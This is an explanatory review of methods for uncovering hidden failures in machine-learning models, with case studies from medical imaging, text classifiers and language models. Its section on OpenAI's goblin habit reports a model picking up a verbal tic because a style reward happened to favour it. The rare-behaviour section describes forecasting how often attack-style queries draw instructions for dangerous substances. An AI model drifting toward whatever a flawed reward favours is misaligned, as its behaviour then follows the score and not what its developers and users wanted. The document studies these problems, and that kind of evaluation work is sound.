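Testing a model at a second hospital still produces an average over all of that hospital's patients. Many such tests have been reassuring. When researchers compare many models, those that do better on new examples from the sources they were trained on usually also do better on data from a new source. This pattern is called accuracy on the line, because plotting one accuracy against the other gives nearly a rising straight line. Some researchers have taken it as a sign that harmful spurious cues are uncommon in practice, since a model that gained accuracy from such cues should lose accuracy where they no longer hold.

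Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the line often results from averaging over very different cases. They measure the pattern with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Before calculating it, they convert accuracies to a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Their method, OODSelect (OOD means out-of-distribution), searches the new data for a subset on which the correlation is as low as possible.

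1. Train many models of different designs on the same familiar data, and measure each one's accuracy on familiar examples it has not seen.
2. Run every model on every example from the new source and record whether it is right.
3. Choose a subset size S and give each new example a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights step by step to minimise

   correlation(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the weighted new examples) + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

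The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strictly. The fourth step is to recalculate the correlation on the chosen examples with models that weren't used to choose them.

For chest X-rays, the researchers trained 1,800 models on four public collections to decide whether an image shows any abnormality, then tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a set of 71,433 images from a single institution. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the original collections and their accuracy on all the MIMIC-CXR images was 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 images, more than three-quarters of MIMIC-CXR, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the original collections tended to do worse on the subset. The overall correlation stayed positive because the better models' gains on the remaining images outweighed their losses on the subset.

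The −0.60 comes from the study's main chart. The detailed results give −0.46 (standard error 0.14) for the same subset size and 0.85 for the full set. Both figures for this subset size are negative, but −0.46 is weaker evidence than −0.60. The evidence is much stronger for smaller subsets, at −0.83 for 50,000 images and −0.99 for 30,000.

The size of the largest such subset varied greatly between datasets. The table uses the detailed results and the researchers' threshold of −0.3; they call a negative correlation weak if it is above that value. The rank correlation in the last column compares only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't distort it.

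| New source | Correlation on all examples | Largest subset at −0.3 or below | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another institution | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments about other demographic groups | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday objects from another photo collection (VLCS) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
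| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wild animals at another camera site | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches, after training on photos, paintings and cartoons (PACS) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

### Could the search have created the pattern?

One objection is that searching 71,433 images for a subset that reverses a correlation will always turn one up. Salaudeen and colleagues compared their subsets with random ones of the same size, and a random 55,000 X-rays gave a correlation of 0.84, about the same as the full set. This rules out erratic correlations from small samples as the explanation. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because random subsets tend to be typical and don't show how easily a search could find an unusual one.

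The held-out models are a better test. The researchers chose the images using 60% of the models, tuned the method on another 20% and calculated the final correlations on the last 20%. If the search had only collected accidental errors made by the first group, the negative correlation should have disappeared in the last group, but it remained. It also remained, though weaker, when the models used for choosing images and the models used for testing came from different architecture families.

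All these models learned from the same training data, so we would expect them to agree if the data encouraged a particular shortcut. But because both steps used the same images, the test shows that other models share the pattern, not that a hospital could recognise the affected patients in advance.

The search does not always succeed, either. In PACS, the correlation was already about zero when the subset reached 750 of the 3,929 sketches. Even the 250-sketch result is doubtful, because its standard error is 0.17 and its rank correlation is positive. The rank correlation for hospital 5 is also positive. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers do not drive their findings. This holds for the X-rays and the online comments, but their figures don't support it for these two datasets.

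Wrong labels are another possible explanation. If an X-ray is wrongly labelled "no finding", a better model is more likely to contradict the label and be marked wrong. The researchers reply that the images models misclassify most often have a correlation near zero, so their method does not just select difficult or mislabelled cases. For the X-rays, however, the 7,500 images misclassified most often had a correlation of −0.44, so this reply is only partly convincing and wrong labels may account for some of the effect.

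The subsets appear to have meaningful content. The selected X-rays differ from the whole collection in patients' sex and race, how often medical devices are visible, and how many patients have conditions in a category covering the lining of the lungs (68% compared with 61%). At the new camera site, the search left out centred bobcats in daylight, which resembled the training pictures, and kept partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots. Nobody has described what the selected tissue slides have in common.

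### Is the best model really the worst?

Ghassemi, who warned that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of new data, is a co-author of this study, and those percentages match its subset sizes for PACS and the chest X-rays. However, a negative correlation is a weaker finding than the warning suggests. Consider five invented models:

| Model | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on the subset |
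|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 74.5% |
| B | 82% | 75.0% |
| C | 84% | 73.0% |
| D | 86% | 74.0% |
| E | 88% | 73.5% |

The correlation here is exactly −0.60. Model E is the best on familiar data and second-worst on the subset, where the best and worst models differ by only two percentage points. A correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is. At −0.60, accuracy on familiar data accounts for 36% of the variation in subset accuracy, and at −0.30 it accounts for only 9%.

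The finding means that choosing a model by its average score does not protect patients in the subset and tends to harm them, slightly or seriously depending on the slope. This is not a reason for a hospital to pick the model with the worst average, because models with better average scores still performed better on the full set of new X-rays.

### Finding slices that nobody has labelled

OODSelect needs hundreds or thousands of models, up to 4,200 per dataset in the study. Developers normally have a single model and want to know where it fails. If they have recorded the relevant groups, they can calculate the model's accuracy on each, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. Otherwise they need a way to search for slices of the data where it performs poorly.

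The simplest approach works on data in tables. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe Slice Finder, which searches for readable conditions such as "country = Germany and gender = male". For each candidate slice, it compares the model's loss with its loss on all the other examples. It reports the slice only if the difference is both statistically significant and large relative to the spread of individual losses:

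effect size = √2 × (average loss in slice − average loss elsewhere) / √(variance in slice + variance elsewhere)

An effect size of 1 means the two sets of losses differ by about one standard deviation. Slice Finder tries short conditions first and, among equally short ones, ranks larger slices higher.

Testing many conditions makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of at least one, and a hundred have a 99% chance. Slice Finder therefore uses a procedure that limits the share of discoveries that are false as the search goes on.

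In one example, a model predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average loss is 0.35 overall, 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for people with doctorates. Random guessing would give 0.69. The effect size for doctorates is 0.33, which is small by the usual conventions, and only about 400 of the 30,000 people have one. The higher loss may also arise because income is harder to predict from census data for highly educated people. Comparing groups helps developers decide where to look, but they still have to work out whether anything is wrong with the model.

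Slice Finder can only use recorded properties, and for images and text the interesting ones usually aren't recorded. *The Spotlight* (d’Eon, d’Eon and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the last set of activations a network computes before its answer. It treats each input as a point in the space of these activations, where nearby inputs tend to be similar, and looks for a region with high average loss. An input at the centre of the region has a weight of 1, and the weight falls to 0 with distance. The total weight must stay above a minimum so that the region can't shrink to a few extreme errors. For images, this minimum was 2% of the dataset. After finding one region, the method discounts the losses there and searches again.

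They applied the method to a model that guessed gender from faces, as the programs in *Gender Shades* did. It found separate regions of faces in profile, young Asian children, faces in shadow, Black faces in poor lighting, and Asian faces. The method used no racial labels, but it found racial groups for which the model performed badly. On Amazon reviews, it found that a model trained on English was classifying Spanish reviews as negative. Listing the reviews with the highest losses would have missed this, since nearly all of those had star ratings that contradicted their text.

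These regions look convincing, but people named them after seeing them. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard, called coherence, under which the errors in a slice should have the same cause. Its method, InfEmbed, uses influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example would change if a given training example had been left out. Two errors count as similar if the same training examples contributed to both. Each test example has one influence value per training example, so InfEmbed compresses these values to about 100 numbers and then clusters the test examples. For each cluster where the model performs poorly, it also lists the training examples that hurt performance most.

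On a standard image model that classified about 69% of test pictures correctly, InfEmbed found 25 slices with a combined accuracy of 34.9%. One slice mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. The most harmful training pictures all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake, so the two kinds of error may well have had a common cause. Grouping the pictures by subject would have separated these errors.

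### How reliable the slices are

To measure how many slices a method misses, researchers test it on models with weak spots they created on purpose. In dcbench, a benchmark of 1,235 such models, the weak spots come from a rare kind of example, a spurious cue or wrong labels. The score is the share of the ten most typical examples in a reported slice that belong to the faulty group. InfEmbed beat an earlier method, Domino, in eight of nine combinations of fault and data type, scoring between 0.55 and 0.81. It scored 0.55 for spurious cues in natural photographs, so nearly half of the examples a developer would look at first did not belong to the faulty group.

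In a second benchmark, SpotCheck, the task is to determine whether an artificial picture contains a square. Wang and colleagues ran InfEmbed on a simplified version and compared it with four other methods.

| Method | Share of weak spots found | Share of reported slices that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% |
| PlaneSpot | 85% | 7% |
| InfEmbed | 91% | 15% |

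InfEmbed found the most weak spots but raised about twice as many false alarms as PlaneSpot. Which method is better depends on how much a false alarm matters. Real models may have many more weak spots than these, with less distinct boundaries.

Even a slice that looks coherent can mislead. InfEmbed tends to group examples that share a true label and a wrong prediction, so a slice can consist almost entirely of errors. In a set of news stories, it found a slice of 45 business stories that the model had all labelled "world". Many mentioned a country, and the researchers suggested that the model might label any text that names a country as "world". Testing this would require checking all business stories that name a country, including those the model labelled correctly.

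*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) confirms that this is a problem for users. Even when people could describe most of the images in a slice, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images fitting that description. Different people also formed different hypotheses about the same slice. No method can find a kind of error that is missing from the data it searches, a limitation that Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

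### Checking a dataset before training

Developers can also look for problems in the data before they train a model. The Jerusalem Post (August 2026), in *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, describes a tool for this from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. One of its developers, Mathias Unberath, described a dataset that combined images from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. The cancer clinic used a different camera and often placed a ruler beside the lesion, so a model could learn to associate rulers with cancer.

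*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool that measures the utility and detectability of each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the clinic. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label. Detectability is how well a model can infer the attribute from the input itself. For example, a ruler that is visible in the picture and reveals a lot about cancer scores high on both, so it is a likely shortcut.

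On 25,331 images of skin lesions, the year of collection and the height and width of the original image had the highest combined scores of all the attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

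Image size is probably a proxy for the camera or clinic. The original size was still detectable after the researchers resized all the images to the same dimensions. To estimate the possible harm, they added an artificial, fully detectable cue with the same utility and measured how much a model's performance dropped when it could no longer rely on the cue. The worst-case drop in AUC was about 0.2, larger than the drop Zech and colleagues saw in Indiana.

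In medical notes, clinical specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks that involved recognising stigmatising language. However, these attributes overlap. All obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat racial groups differently. In intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading.

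G-AUDIT identifies shortcuts that a model could use, but it can't show that a given model will use them. Its image-only predecessor, *Data AUDIT* (2023), provides some evidence on this point, because its scores reliably identified nearly invisible artefacts that biased models in experiments with hundreds of trained models. Both tools can check only recorded attributes, so they will miss a ruler that no one has noted. They are also designed to find misleading correlations, and a group can be far too rare without any. The zero utility for skin colour means that it was uninformative about malignancy in these data, which doesn't show whether the collection has enough patients with dark skin.

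### Language models that are right most of the time

It is hard even to list the relevant groups for language models, because people can ask them about anything. One alternative is to ask simple questions repeatedly and in slightly different forms. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (November 2026) introduced a test of 544 such questions and made about a fifth of them public. The questions come in sets of four close variants and include tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam.

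Researchers at Google tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and scored 100% when one success among repeated attempts was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

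Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. The results could therefore occur without a hidden group of questions that the models always fail. They show that the models can solve these problems, but not reliably, which matters if a business wants to run thousands of tasks without checking each one.

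Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses in current models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if reviewers thought a failure would look absurd. A random sample of simple questions would produce fewer errors, so these scores do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

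### Failures too rare to see in a test

A test of a few hundred or a few thousand questions will usually miss a failure that happens once in a million. If a model fails on a fraction p of queries, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent queries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate p is one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. A test of a million queries has a 63% chance, and reaching 95% takes about three million. Over a billion queries in use, the model would fail about 1,000 times. A test of 1,000 queries with no failures is still compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion queries. An average accuracy of 99.9999% may be excellent for spelling correction but unacceptable if each failure helps someone make a chemical weapon.

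Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small tests. A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one tomorrow. The researchers estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives them information even when no test answer was harmful. If the probabilities for n queries are p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

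1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and larger samples contain more of these extremes. Jones and colleagues found that the extremes often grow in a regular way. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extends it.

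They tested this on Claude models with queries designed to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the probabilities. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. The average error was still about a factor of 50, so developers can use these forecasts to tell that a problem is likely to appear, but not to estimate its rate precisely.

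The experiments' forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion means covering a million times as many. The researchers think the same line could be extended further, but they haven't checked it at that scale. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses the statistics of extreme values to forecast risk on unseen queries. It split 7,725 queries into 30% for testing and 70% for simulated use, so its forecasts covered only a little over twice as many queries as the test.

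Both approaches assume that the test queries come from the same source as the queries the model receives in use. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and that people may start using it for new purposes. A forecast based on an unrepresentative sample can then be badly wrong, for the same reason that an average score can.

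## Case reports: faults found by examining how a model decides

Measuring accuracy across groups can show where a model fails, but often not why. To find out why, people have examined what individual models' answers depend on, and a few of their findings have become standard examples in the field.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score for each patient characteristic. But the researchers decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

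*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. A less accurate method in the same project produced readable rules, one of which assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner, according to Caruana's lecture slides, *Transparent ML* (2017).

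The project was meant to predict risk before anyone decided on treatment, but its data recorded deaths after treatment. A model that had learned the asthma pattern could therefore lead doctors to send home patients who urgently needed hospital care. Its test score would not reveal the danger, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients.

The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the pattern. They knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks contained. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive intensive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. They went ahead with logistic regression instead, in which anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

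Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a generalised additive model (GAM). This kind of model calculates a patient's risk as a sum of separate terms:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Each f is a curve that the model learns for one characteristic, and people can read it as a graph. Logistic regression is the special case in which every graph is a straight line. The researchers also included a few terms for pairs of characteristics, such as age and cancer. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), which combine many decision trees and are hard to read.

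You look up the patient's value on each term's graph and add the result to the total. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.20. The age graph contributes −0.27 for a patient under 50 and about +0.35 for one aged 86. If all the other terms are zero, the predicted risk is 7.8% for the younger patient and 13.6% for the older one.

The asthma graph showed the old pattern again, with a negative score for patients who had the disease. An expert can repair this by setting the term to zero or by redrawing the graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Setting a term to zero doesn't bias the predictions overall, because the method shifts every graph so that it averages zero across the training patients. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes another repair, which is to add the missing feature that asthma was standing in for and retrain. The new model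 would probably show that asthma itself raises the risk.

The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed these patterns in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause but called for further investigation before anyone edited the terms. The graph for heart rate exposed a gap in the records. Nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, and 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, apparently because staff had entered normal values as zero.

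Even when a model's terms are readable, a person must judge whether a pattern is wrong. *GAM Changer* (2021) presents an editing tool and applies it to a similar pneumonia model, in which the predicted likelihood of death jumps by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87. Users can replace the jump with a gradual rise from 81 to 87. In the example, this edit adds two false alarms, a negligible increase, but finding the true effect of age would take further causal experiments. Experts are also more likely to question a surprising graph than one that matches their expectations, so they could miss a harmful pattern that looks medically plausible.

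### Should important models be readable by design?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation from a second method can't match the original model in every case. If it did, it could replace the original. Some explanations must therefore be wrong, and users can't easily tell which ones. She adds that when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure, readable models often predict about as well as opaque ones. The pneumonia results support this.

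The usual reply is that readable models are hard to build for images and text. A single pixel means something different in every photograph, so a doctor would learn nothing from a graph of risk against one pixel's brightness. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) similarly argues that a linear model with five to ten features is too limited for text. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures. People can follow the comparison, but they still depend on the network's own measure of similarity.

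Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody could be expected to study a graph of every term, so they showed the six terms that contributed most to the prediction for each of three patients. This makes individual predictions understandable, but a reviewer may miss a faulty term if it rarely contributes much to the predictions they check.

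### A copyright tag on photographs of horses

For opaque models, people have to rely on explanations produced afterwards. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used such explanations in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) to compare two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically and then applies a linear rule.

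The network was better overall than the Fisher vector classifier, but the two were almost equal at recognising horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures of horses above other pictures, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

The researchers examined both with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which produces an attribution map. LRP starts with the model's output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

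relevance of neuron i = sum over j of (contribution of i to j ÷ all contributions to j) × relevance of j

If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and two earlier neurons contributed 2 and 1 to it, those neurons get relevances of 4 and 2. The total stays the same at each step, so the pixels' scores add up to the original output. Lapuschkin and colleagues used adapted rules for the Fisher vector classifier. Its maps are coarser because one of these rules spreads relevance evenly over each patch.

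The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but for some pictures the other classifier's maps highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed this in almost a decade of using the collection. The test pictures had the tags too, so relying on them improved the classifier's test score.

A map only suggests what a model depends on, so the researchers tested the suggestion by editing some images. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network's predictions.

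Looking through thousands of maps by hand is slow, so the team also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of the chosen class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size, such as 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, which forms a network of maps.
4. Calculate a set of numbers, called eigenvalues, that describe how well connected this network is. Several values close to zero followed by a sudden jump indicate that the maps fall into that many nearly separate clusters.
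5. Show the clusters to a person, who decides whether each one reflects a sensible strategy.

For horses, SpRAy found four clusters: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. The last cluster shows that the tags were not the only misleading cue in these photographs.

SpRAy also exposed a fault in the better model. The neural network accepted only square images, so the researchers had filled the margins of other pictures by repeating their border pixels. This usually added a plain blue strip to pictures of aeroplanes, and the network had learned to use the strip as evidence of an aeroplane. Filling the margins differently strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this fault when they inspected the network's maps for all 20 classes by hand.

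Both diagnoses suggest simple repairs, such as removing the tags and filling the margins differently before retraining. The network may not have relied on the tag because it was pretrained on ImageNet, a far larger and more varied dataset. Researchers also use SpRAy to assign the group labels that some repair methods need, although Delzer and Bender found that it worked poorly with complex features and very small groups.

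### Wolves in the snow

A classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background is probably the best-known example of a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues made it faulty on purpose, although Delzer and Bender, and also Lapuschkin and colleagues, cite it among faults that arose by accident. Ribeiro and colleagues chose 20 training pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then fitted a simple classifier to features from an existing image network. On 60 further pictures, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

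They wanted to test LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method that works on any classifier because it needs only the inputs and outputs. For an image, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies with random patches greyed out. It runs the model on every copy and then fits a simple linear formula that predicts the model's output from which patches are visible. The formula is the one that minimises

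sum over copies of closeness to the original × (model's output − formula's output)²

while using no more than a set number of patches. Copies that resemble the original count more, so the formula describes the model's behaviour near that one picture. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability of "wolf" for the full picture, 85% with the animal greyed out and 20% with the snow greyed out. LIME would give the snow a large weight and the animal a small one.

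The researchers showed ten predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue, and 10 trusted the model. Afterwards, 25 mentioned the cue and 3 trusted the model. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from further thought. The cue was also obvious enough that almost half of the students suspected it without LIME.

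The same paper reports a fault that the researchers did not plant. A text classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94.0% accuracy on test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the messages' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were labeled "Atheism". Even without the headers, the classifier used the names of frequent contributors.

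To see how much this mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier labeled 57.3% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then removed many of the unhelpful words from the training data and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the test messages fell to 88.6%. On the web pages it rose to 69.0%, which was only a partial repair.

LIME can describe a fault only in terms of the parts of the input it switches on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so no selection of patches can show what the model is using. LIME's linear formula can also be a poor approximation if the model's behaviour changes sharply between very similar inputs.

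### COVID-19 detectors and the source of an X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models using the same kind of network and data. The 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from one US hospital, and the 408 with it came from a public collection of images taken from scientific papers and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly in the training data.

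The models did very well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. In this case, an ordinary test on outside data revealed the problem before anyone used an interpretability method. The researchers ruled out some other explanations by showing that simpler models had the same problem, as did models tested only on COVID-19 cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

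The researchers then looked for the cues the model used with an attribution method called Expected Gradients. The method gradually changes a reference image into the patient's X-ray, measures how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel along the way, and multiplies that sensitivity by the pixel's change in brightness between the two images. It averages the results over many reference images to give each pixel a final score. Some maps of these scores highlighted the lungs, where a doctor would look. Others highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side, arrows on images taken from papers, or the edges of the picture.

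DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones. Their GAN altered COVID-negative X-rays to look COVID-positive, and vice versa. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which matches real signs of the disease, but it also added or removed side markers and changed the image borders. Because the GAN had learned from the X-rays and not from the classifiers, these changes showed which cues were available to the classifiers. The classifiers' predictions reliably switched when they were given the altered images.

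Finally, they edited X-rays. They swapped the side markers between an image of a patient with COVID-19 and an image of a patient without it. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving one patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These results come from single images, so they don't show how much each cue contributed across all patients.

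Some shortcuts also work on images from another hospital, so a model that uses them could seem to generalise. In the images from Spain, for instance, patients' positions differed between positive and negative cases in a similar way. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease. They did not measure that share directly, but inferred it from the half that disappeared on outside data and the evidence that shortcuts accounted for some of the rest.

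They proposed using X-rays collected and processed in the same way as those the model will be used on, and predicting something closer to the visible disease, such as a severity score. Using similar sources is not enough by itself. Models trained on the Spanish X-rays, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same region, also did well on familiar data and badly on outside data.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later checked four COVID-19 collections for differences in sharpness and contrast. It found them in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in the other three, which medical professionals had curated. This supports the case for careful curation, although a collection without such differences can still contain misleading markers.

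### Why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins

Language models can pick up odd habits that no accuracy test measures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The problem did not show up in any evaluation score or training statistic. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was strangely overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the team to check for those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

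The company was not alarmed by this until the numbers rose again with GPT-5.4. Staff then compared responses across ChatGPT's personality settings. The "Nerdy" setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the other settings combined.

OpenAI next examined the training, which had used reinforcement learning. In this method, a model produces answers, each answer gets an automatic score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help compare answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

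This explained the habit under the Nerdy setting but not elsewhere. The team therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, which suggests the habit had spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Some fine-tuning data consists of answers written by earlier models, so a habit can enter the next model's training data and grow stronger.

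The tools OpenAI names all count or compare text. The investigators measured word frequencies in users' conversations, compared reward scores for pairs of answers, tracked mention rates during training, and searched the fine-tuning data. They found out what the behaviour depended on by studying the model's outputs and training, and the post describes no examination of its activations or weights.

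The evidence for the cause is strong but indirect, because the post does not report that OpenAI trained otherwise identical models with and without the reward. Researchers can study this kind of spread more directly by creating the habit themselves. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a model on thousands of ordinary questions whose answers all mention a goblin.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in its Codex instructions not to mention goblins, which suppresses the habit without removing it from the model. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the ban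 also covered raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they were clearly relevant.

### How many faults go unnoticed?

These cases show that such faults exist and can be found, but the first sign of trouble often came from something other than an explanation. Poor results on outside data prompted the search for the COVID-19 shortcuts, users' complaints drew attention to the goblins, and Ribeiro and colleagues already knew about the snow. The horse and aeroplane classifiers are the clearest examples of an explanation exposing an unsuspected fault in an opaque model.

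In the aeroplane case, specialists had looked at the relevant maps and seen nothing wrong. They know they missed the fault only because a second method later found it. Most inspections have no second check, so the number of missed faults is unknown.

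## Controlled experiments: do explanations reveal a fault planted on purpose?

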